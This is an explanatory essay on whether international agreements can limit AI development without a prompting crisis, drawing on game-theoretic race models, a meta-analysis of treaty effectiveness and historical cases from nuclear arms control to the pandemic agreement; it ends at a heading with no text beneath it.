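# How far international agreements can limit AI development without a crisis

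## Why governments and companies resist limits on AI

International limits on AI development are rules agreed between states on what companies, laboratories and government agencies may build, train or release. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but development continued. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

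Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues observe in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that most criticism of such appeals concerns feasibility. Critics argue that any country that stopped would fall behind those that continued, so each has reason to continue even if all would be better off stopping together. The strength of that argument depends on the kind of limit, the kind of agreement and what each government believes about the danger.

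### What a limit is, and what an agreement changes

Limits on AI differ greatly in how much they restrict. A government can ban one use of AI, such as letting software decide on a nuclear launch, without restricting the technology itself. It can require tests before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mandatory tests of how far a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. A government can also cap compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, by forbidding any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), called a compute threshold. Pacing holds progress below the speed that competition would produce, and a moratorium stops it. A ban on one use may close a single market to a developer, while a moratorium can end its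 whole business, and a government that accepts a moratorium has to trust that no rival is training in secret.

States can put any of these into a binding agreement, which is a treaty or other commitment that creates obligations under international law. They can also use soft law, which consists of declarations, codes and pledges that state what the parties should do without legally obliging them to do it. Soft law is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and lets the parties change their minds when nobody knows how a technology will develop. However, legal form is a poor guide to how much an agreement changes, because a treaty may only require what its parties already planned to do, while a pledge may lead a company to give up a product.

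Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define an agreement's depth as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Compliance is whether the parties do what the agreement says, however little that is. Other scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds as few in a district that has cut rehearsals as in one that has not, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. The orchestra that rehearses less may simply have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may keep their treaties because they choose ones that require little change, and they seldom spend years negotiating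 a treaty they expect to be broken.

A worked example in the same paper shows why deeper treaties need longer punishments for cheating. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for a time. A punishment of two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a permanent return to high tariffs supports a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures come from one invented case, but the pattern is relevant to AI because the limits that would matter most are also the ones a party would gain most by breaking.

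A crisis is a visible disaster or near-disaster that sharply changes what leaders will give up to prevent another. A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger but does limited harm. People dispute the border between them because an event that does little harm can still have a large effect on leaders. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and killed very few people, yet Baker and colleagues group it with the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a threat that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation. They list a terrorist attack, a near miss and experimental results that give clear evidence of severe danger among the events that might do the same for AI. Such an experiment might have no victims, so it would be a warning shot at most if events are classified by harm, but a crisis if they are classified by political effect and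 governments then acted. However, if a crisis is defined only as whatever makes leaders act, the claim that leaders act only after a crisis is true by definition and can't be tested.

### The race as a game

The argument that whoever stops falls behind can be stated precisely using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this version, two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to limit their AI development or race, without seeing the other's decision. The numbers below show how much each state values each result, with state A's value first.

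| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to limit AI development or race, and higher scores mean better outcomes. If B limits, A gets 3 by limiting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by limiting and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both limited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to limit does not help by itself, since each side would gain by breaking it.

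Detection can change that. Suppose A and B have agreed to limit development and A considers cheating. If B notices, which happens with probability *p*, B resumes racing and A gets 1. If B doesn't notice, A gets 4. Cheating is therefore worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average. Complying is worth 3, so A does better by complying once *p* exceeds one third. Inspectors who missed six violations in ten would still be enough to deter A. B's threat to resume racing is also believable, because if A races, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by continuing to limit.

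The result depends on how much A values racing alone. If A thinks it is worth 10, cheating yields 10 − 9*p*, and the chance of detection has to exceed seven ninths to deter cheating. The result also assumes that B notices in time. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out that the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation in an endlessly repeated game, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the mental work that people do, would arrive only once. A cheater who builds AGI before the rival reacts may no longer have to fear punishment.

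If the racer fears an accident with a system built in haste, the reward for racing alone in the original table might fall from 4 to 2. State A then does best to limit if B limits, since 3 beats 2, but still does best to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, and both states prefer restraint. The obstacle is doubt about what the other side will do, which is why researchers call this situation a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt.

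Whether government A limits AI development depends on how much it trusts government B to do the same. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to A, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and limiting alone 0. If A believes that B will limit with probability *t*, limiting is worth 3*t* and racing is worth 1 + *t*, so A limits when *t* is above one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) values mutual restraint at 10, and that figure lowers the threshold to one in nine. If being left behind is a calamity, so that limiting alone is worth −4 instead of 0, and mutual restraint is again worth 3, the threshold rises to five-sixths. A government can therefore sincerely agree that restraint is best for everyone and still race because it doesn't trust the other side enough.

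### Beliefs, detection and rewards

In these calculations, three things can change whether governments accept limits: what they believe about the danger, how likely each is to notice the other cheating, and what rewards or penalties come with an agreement.

Much of the recent argument is about beliefs. A 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely disaster must be before a state does better to wait when its rival waits. Let the world without superintelligence be worth 0, winning the race be worth *W*, and disaster be worth −*D*. If its rival waits, a state gains by building only if its chance of success times *W* exceeds the chance of disaster times *D*, which means the chance of disaster must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). A leader who thinks disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good must therefore believe the chance of disaster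 is at least 50 percent before it makes sense to match a rival's restraint. For a leader who thinks disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

Abraham and colleagues find a similar split between two kinds of game, using a different model. In it, a state that hurries while its rival is cautious is more likely to come first, but both states suffer a shared harm if either hurries. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from the better odds is larger than that harm, and a coordination problem when it is smaller. Roussel and colleagues, who assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, add that the answer depends on how far apart the rivals are. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that each state would race whatever the other did until catastrophe is about 1.6 times as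 bad as victory is good. Above that point, each would stop if it trusted the other to stop, and above roughly 8.9 times, each would stop even if the other did not. When one state is well ahead, it is also possible that the leader prefers to pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to win.

These papers refute the claim that racing is rational whatever one believes, but they cannot show which game the United States and China are in, because nobody can observe the inputs. For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, racing stops being rational when the chance of disaster reaches about 10 percent. AI researchers are split around that threshold. In surveys cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Roussel and colleagues also take new safety institutes and summit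 declarations as signs that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. This evidence is weak, because a government can found an institute without giving up anything in the race.

Both governments also have to hold this belief. If one values racing alone at 2 and the other still values it at 4, the unworried state races, and the worried one does best to race too. A crisis could change every government's estimate of the danger at once, and each leader would know that the others had seen the same thing. Without a crisis, persuasion has to work on each government separately.

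Katzke and Futerman try to persuade advocates of racing from premises those advocates already accept. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would overpower any army. If so, they argue, a rival with nuclear weapons has reason to attack the project before it is finished, a loss of control would be fatal to the country that built the system, and whoever commanded it could overturn that country's constitution, so winning looks little better than losing. The argument is strong against people who expect a sudden, decisive advantage, but weaker against those who expect AI to strengthen economies and armies gradually. It also doesn't address the view that Katzke and Futerman found dominant in American politics when they wrote, that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

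An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is keeping to a limit may also learn what else it does, and a state may prefer an expensive arms race to that exposure. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who regard the trade-off between transparency and security as the main reason arms control is rare. The trade-off is most severe when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. AI in general fits that description, but a project to build superintelligence might not, as long as it needs very large, recognisable data centres. Checking such projects would depend on methods that are still being developed.

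Rewards and penalties change the numbers in the table. If a state loses trade or access to chips when it races alone, its payoff for doing so may fall from 4 to 2, even if its view of accidents stays the same. Rewards can make cooperation more valuable. *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside enforcer because each side would lose by leaving. In the RAND model, too, cooperation is easier to sustain if careful development earns more than hurried development in the years before AGI arrives.

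### Racing to the Precipice

Most of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everybody. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

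In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where a larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times *e*, the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also adds a risk of ε in the one case in *n* in which the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams grows, and rises as skill matters more.

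Armstrong and colleagues then model the case where each team knows only its own capability, and finally the case where each team knows everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster their formulas give when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
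| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In nearly every case in the model, danger rises as teams know more about capability. When teams can see one another's capability, the leader cuts precautions to stay in front if the runner-up is close behind. A team that knows nothing about capability can't tell whether a rival is close, so it doesn't react this way. This result weighs against the hope that openness between rivals will calm a race, although the model concerns only knowledge of capability and contains no agreement to verify. An inspection that confirmed compliance without showing how good a country's researchers are would not trigger this effect.

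The finding on information also assumes that the highest score always wins, which is not true of real research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A half-point lead might give a 62 percent chance of victory in a race full of luck and over 99 percent in a very decisive one. Rivals who learn one another's strength may find that they are close and cut corners, as before, or that they are far apart and relax. The second effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so in most races it is safer for both sides to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own. The history of the atomic bomb gives this some support. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing to help create the bomb had he known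 that Germany would fail to build one.

Other assumptions matter as much for the prospects of an agreement. In the 2013 model, disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success. When Roussel and colleagues allowed it to be worse and had the players choose between racing and pausing, the trust problem appeared and a pact became possible. The 2013 model also treats every team as equally hostile and settles the race in a single move. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of risky technology races between states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the dangerous technology unless it catches up with the leader.

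Few experiments have tested whether people behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose each round between a safe move that advanced them one step and an unsafe move that advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had expected more caution at 90 percent than at 60 but found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the previous round, and players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

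The patterns in how players reacted come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. Also, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both. Even so, the result suggests that telling racers the danger is greater may do little while they are watching a rival pull ahead.

### The same pressure inside companies

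Companies build most frontier models, and they compete much as states do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which races broke out between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and between states directly. Companies raced especially when governments gave them broad freedom and ignored the risks.

Companies resist limits partly because they depend on investors. A developer has to pay for data centres years before it knows what the models trained in them will earn, and investors supply the money because they expect the developer to be among the leaders. Roussel and colleagues mention Alibaba, whose chief executive Eddie Wu announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company that holds a model back for six months still has to pay for its data centres. Meanwhile,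 its customers can often switch to a competitor's model fairly easily, and researchers who want to work on the strongest systems can leave too. Losing either makes it harder to raise more money. Managers who want to go slower may therefore find that they can't do so without endangering the business unless they have no close competitor.

Companies' conduct fits this account. Baker and colleagues list leading companies that fell short of commitments to invest in safety, reportedly made safety culture a lower priority or rushed products out. Abraham and colleagues recount that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. None of these episodes proves that competition was the cause, since a company may neglect safety simply to save money.

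A government can impose the same rule on every company in its country, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying, and some company leaders asked for something like this in 2026. States have no such remedy for competition with each other, and a domestic rule doesn't bind companies abroad. Baker and colleagues describe how lobbyists in Washington defeated a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, while Chinese authorities retreated from stricter proposals amid similar worries. Competition between states thus becomes an argument against domestic limits, even those a country could safely adopt whatever its rival did.

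### Reasons other than the race

Some resistance to limits on AI would remain even if there were only one country in the world. The most obvious reason is the benefits AI may bring. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that it could add up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, and governments also hope for better medicine, faster science and more productive public services. Forecasts of that size are guesswork, but a delay would harm identifiable people, such as patients waiting for a treatment, while its benefit would be a disaster that did not happen. A government that faces elections every few years therefore has good reason to prefer growth it can show voters.

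Doubt about the risk is a more direct reason to resist limits. People who think superintelligence is distant or impossible, or who expect engineers to solve the problems of control as they arise, see only drawbacks in a moratorium. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that a unilateral halt would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Only the last of these three objections concerns a race. In terms of the game, people who doubt the risk prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. There is then no better outcome that the two sides are failing to reach, so the situation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a problem of trust. Perfect detection of violations would not help, because a state with this preference does not want the agreement.

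Sovereignty is a further obstacle, especially to more demanding agreements. A declaration lets a government interpret its own promises, but a cap on compute with inspections would let foreigners into data centres that may also serve the army and the intelligence services. It would also give an outside body a say over an industry that ministers regard as strategic. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

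Companies and countries that are behind in AI have a different worry about power, which is that limits would keep them behind. A ceiling on training would let today's leading companies keep their models, customers and data while forbidding newcomers the training they need to catch up. Expensive tests burden small firms more than large ones. Countries without a frontier industry may suspect that a treaty drafted by two or three AI powers would also favor the leaders. The suspicion is reasonable, but concern about concentrated power can also support limits, because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a race that somebody wins could concentrate power far more than a treaty would. The suspicion still makes agreement harder to reach, since states and firms that are behind will want something in exchange for staying there, such as a share in the benefits, access to the technology or a date on which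 the limit lapses.

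## How well treaties have worked, and whether crises produce them

Even if a government overcomes all these objections and signs a treaty, the treaty may change little. Steven Hoffman, a lawyer and professor of global health at York University in Toronto, led a ten-year project to measure how often treaties achieve their aims. He and his colleagues published the result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022 as *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*.

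### A review of 224 studies

The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find every study that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224, but only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically. Co-author Mathieu Poirier says in an interview, Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, that they analysed 53 treaties.

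The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 has a Z-statistic of 2, and so does an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. A Z-statistic reflects how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a tiny effect can score highly if the study has enough data.

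Only trade and finance treaties had a measurable effect in the intended direction. The table combines that result with the counts in *More harm than good*, a report on the study in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

| Policy area | Treaties | Treaties with an enforcement mechanism | Measurable intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade and finance** | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| **Environment** | 5 | 2 | No |
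| **Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security** | 28 | 0 | No |

A "no" in the last column means that the pooled effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so individual treaties in that group may still have worked. Some treaties seem to have backfired. The team linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to a decrease. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

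The team also compared four kinds of treaty provision. Transparency rules require parties to share information, oversight bodies monitor the parties, complaint procedures provide a way to hear grievances, and enforcement mechanisms let a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty in any other field is unlikely to be worth the effort unless it has an enforcement mechanism.

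The evidence does not fully support that advice. Outside trade and finance, only two of the treaties had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. Anything else those two had in common could explain why they did better.

Treaties negotiated among a handful of countries tended to work better than those with hundreds of signatories, perhaps because large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since few countries can build frontier models. Effects were also largest when researchers measured them at signing, much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty took legal force. Poirier suggests in Nautilus that negotiations, with the press and campaigners watching, may influence governments more than the resulting law does. Governments may instead sign when they are already changing course, in which case the change would have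 happened without the treaty.

### What the review cannot show about arms control

The team looked only at treaties among more than two countries, so they left out the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. Security treaties make up an unspecified part of the review's group of 28. The project also began with a different purpose, and its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, does not include security among its examples of policy areas to compare. The plan does list comparisons by policy area and enforcement, so the team did not choose those two after seeing the results.

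The definition of enforcement matters too. In the game described earlier, one state complies because cheating would lead the other to resume racing. No court or committee imposes that penalty, so a treaty that relied on it would count as having no enforcement mechanism. The weak result for oversight is similarly hard to apply to AI. Oversight includes both a committee that reads governments' reports on their own prisons and a team of inspectors counting missiles, but a rival can act on what the inspectors find.

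It is especially hard to measure a treaty's effect statistically when nearly every state has joined. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all but five of the parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the ideal experiment would compare the real world with one in which the treaty never existed. Comparing members with non-members is a poor substitute, because a state that wants nuclear weapons has reason not to join.

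Sceptics therefore say that the treaty only screens its members, meaning that it attracts states that had no plans for nuclear weapons and is then credited with their restraint. A second article, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, concludes that the treaty probably did restrain some states, although nobody is likely to prove it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), written in a dispute over the effects of an international monetary commitment, argues that a treaty can both screen and restrain its members. A treaty may attract mostly willing states and still hold them to their promise when a new government is tempted to break it.

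North Korea joined the NPT, left it and tested a bomb in 2006. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that calling this a plain failure overlooks detection. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that North Korea's plutonium did not match what it had declared. This gave other governments 14 years' warning, although they failed to stop the programme. A study that counts only which countries obtained the bomb leaves out the benefit of that warning.

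### Why states keep their promises

Hoffman's team asked whether treaties achieve their aims. An older dispute is about why states mostly comply with their treaties, and whether that is a good sign. Chayes and Chayes (1993) were optimistic in *On Compliance*. They doubted that anyone could measure overall compliance, and asked how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they thought it reasonable to assume that states tend to comply, because governments lack the time to reconsider every obligation each year, officials follow established rules by habit, and states have already bargained over the text to make it fit their interests.

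On this view most breaches are not deliberate. The wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to keep its promise, or social and economic conditions may change after it signs. The remedies are then clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. Chayes and Chayes thought putting sanctions into treaties was "largely a waste of time", as quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006).

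Downs and colleagues answered Chayes and Chayes three years later with the argument about depth and the school orchestra. They saw "precious little evidence" that states would keep more demanding agreements, such as steeper arms cuts or stricter environmental standards, without better enforcement. A footnote in Chayes and Chayes gives an example that supports their critics' argument. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

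The managerial explanation also fits some breaches poorly. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 set limits on air pollution for European and North American states. Some parties failed to meet their obligations even though the wording was clear and they had enough time, and states with greater political capacity did no better than the others.

Both arguments apply to AI. If governments had to report the results of safety tests, many early breaches would probably come from confusion over what counts as a new model or from regulators having too few engineers. A cap on training compute would be closer to the treaties Downs and colleagues had in mind, because a state could gain a great deal by secretly breaking it. Openness would help in both cases, since Chayes and Chayes also expected states to be deterred from cheating if they were likely to be caught, even without formal sanctions.

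### What four disasters produced

If states ordinarily choose treaties that require little of them, a crisis might make them accept more. People who say that serious limits need a crisis may mean that such limits never come without one, or that a crisis reliably produces them. The main evidence on the first claim comes from the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers and the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Four disasters show what a crisis can add. Two of them are usually cited for the second claim and two against it.

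During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had urgent replies read out on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link. People had suggested such a link before, but the crisis made the need obvious. The hotline was cheap and did not require either side to give up weapons.

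The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 went further, committing the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and British proposed a draft that covered the same three environments. The Soviet Union rejected it but accepted similar terms the next summer. The crisis, along with years of public alarm about radioactive fallout, therefore seems to have sped up a treaty that was already in draft.

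The crisis did not settle the hardest question, inspection. A complete ban would have covered underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three. Neither would move further, even months after coming close to nuclear war, so they left out underground tests and banned only the kinds that each could detect from outside the other's territory. Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing. The treaty had some depth, since it ended a kind of testing that both had used heavily, but it did little to slow weapons development.

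After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, on 26 September, IAEA members adopted two conventions. One obliges a state to notify others quickly of an accident whose radiation might cross a border, and the other covers emergency assistance. Negotiators could work so fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two preceding years, and the accident led states to turn these into binding agreements.

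A duty to report was a real change for a government that had just hidden an accident, but the notification convention did not require any country to close a reactor or make one safer. States agreed on a general treaty about nuclear plant safety only in 1994, and even that treaty relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and carries no penalties.

The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 led to no new worldwide treaty. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency endorsed a voluntary action plan that September. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety so that safety aims for new reactors would also apply to existing ones, which could have meant expensive upgrades. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in February 2015 a conference in Vienna adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Even after Fukushima, countries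 with many old reactors were unwilling to accept the cost of upgrades by treaty. National and regional responses were much stronger. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power within about a decade, and the European Union wrote a similar safety aim into binding law in 2014.

Covid-19 did far more harm than the other three events. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Heads of government called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, but negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024. WHO's member states adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. By then the United States had withdrawn from the talks.

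The assembly had also postponed the most contested part, an annex on sharing pathogens, and states cannot sign the agreement until they finish this annex. Under it, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Poorer countries fear handing over samples and then waiting longest for vaccines, as many did during Covid-19. In July 2026, WHO (2026) reported that members agreed they needed more time. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and that some delegates saw no reason to rush. That same month, one of the agreement's negotiators cautioned against delay, according to *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against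 Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026).

The talks gained pace in November. Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined their leadership (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After two weeks of meetings in Geneva, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Nearly seven years after the pandemic began, the agreement is still not binding on any country. Governments now aim to put the annex before the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

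States moved faster where they already had a treaty to build on. In June 2024 they amended the legally binding International Health Regulations, and among other changes created a new level of alert for pandemic emergencies. As after Chernobyl, they agreed more easily on warnings than on who should bear the costs.

### Why a crisis opens only a short window

Political scientists call a sudden event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland describes such events as rare, harmful or potentially harmful, concentrated in a particular place or group, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He studied American policy on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect on policy depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use it. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil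 off Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress passed an oil pollution law, ending a deadlock of more than a decade.

John Kingdon offered a reason for such timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He argued that a window for change opens when attention to a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. It soon closes, usually before anyone can develop a new proposal. Both writers studied one country's politics, but the four cases fit the pattern fairly well. Texts for the test ban and the Chernobyl convention already existed when the window opened. Pandemic negotiators had to work out a new bargain over vaccines, and WHO declared the Covid-19 emergency over in May 2023, two years before they had an agreement to adopt.

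Acting quickly after a crisis also carries risks. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Few international rules have come into force so quickly or bound so many countries. But the resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments used the laws they passed in response against political opponents. An AI rule written within weeks of a disaster could be just as vague. It might also ban whatever caused that disaster and leave more dangerous systems unregulated.

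A crisis can also make rivals compete harder. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1962, and many historians think that backing down in the Cuban Missile Crisis made it more determined to catch up, which it did within about a decade. A government that suffered an AI attack might similarly decide that it needed stronger AI of its own. And if the first major disaster were a permanent loss of control over AI, it would be too late for an agreement to help.

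## Biological weapons and blinding lasers: bans agreed without a disaster

States banned biological weapons in 1972 and blinding laser weapons in 1995, neither time in response to a recent catastrophe. Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War, but that was a generation before the 1972 ban. When states banned blinding lasers, there was no confirmed case of an army using a laser weapon to blind people in battle. These bans show that governments can give up a weapon without a crisis. Whether they also suggest that governments would give up a technology they badly want depends on what the parties lost by agreeing.

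### The American renunciation of 1969

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an American complex that included a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site at Dugway in Utah. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union offered nothing in return.

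Officials had reason to think that giving up biological weapons would be a small loss. Most germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they are of little use in a battle. Wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, and an epidemic can spread to the attacker's own troops. Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and it kept its chemical weapons.

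However, secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The article suggests that planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. Nixon's announcement was partly meant to persuade such countries that the weapons had little military use, which the article calls misleading. The United States was giving up weapons that added little to its own strength but could have greatly strengthened a weaker enemy.

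Domestic politics also mattered. Critics were attacking the government for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near Dugway after a nerve gas test. The sheep deaths were a kind of warning shot, but they involved a chemical weapon, and the government kept its chemical arsenal.

In 1968 Britain proposed that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both together but gave way in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A vaccine maker may therefore grow anthrax bacteria, but a government may not grow them for a bomb. Chemical weapons, which armies valued more, remained legal to possess until states concluded a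 separate convention in the 1990s.

The Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States, which was already destroying its stocks, though it did make it harder for a later president to restart the weapons program. The Soviet Union would have had to give up far more.

### The Soviet programme and the missing inspectors

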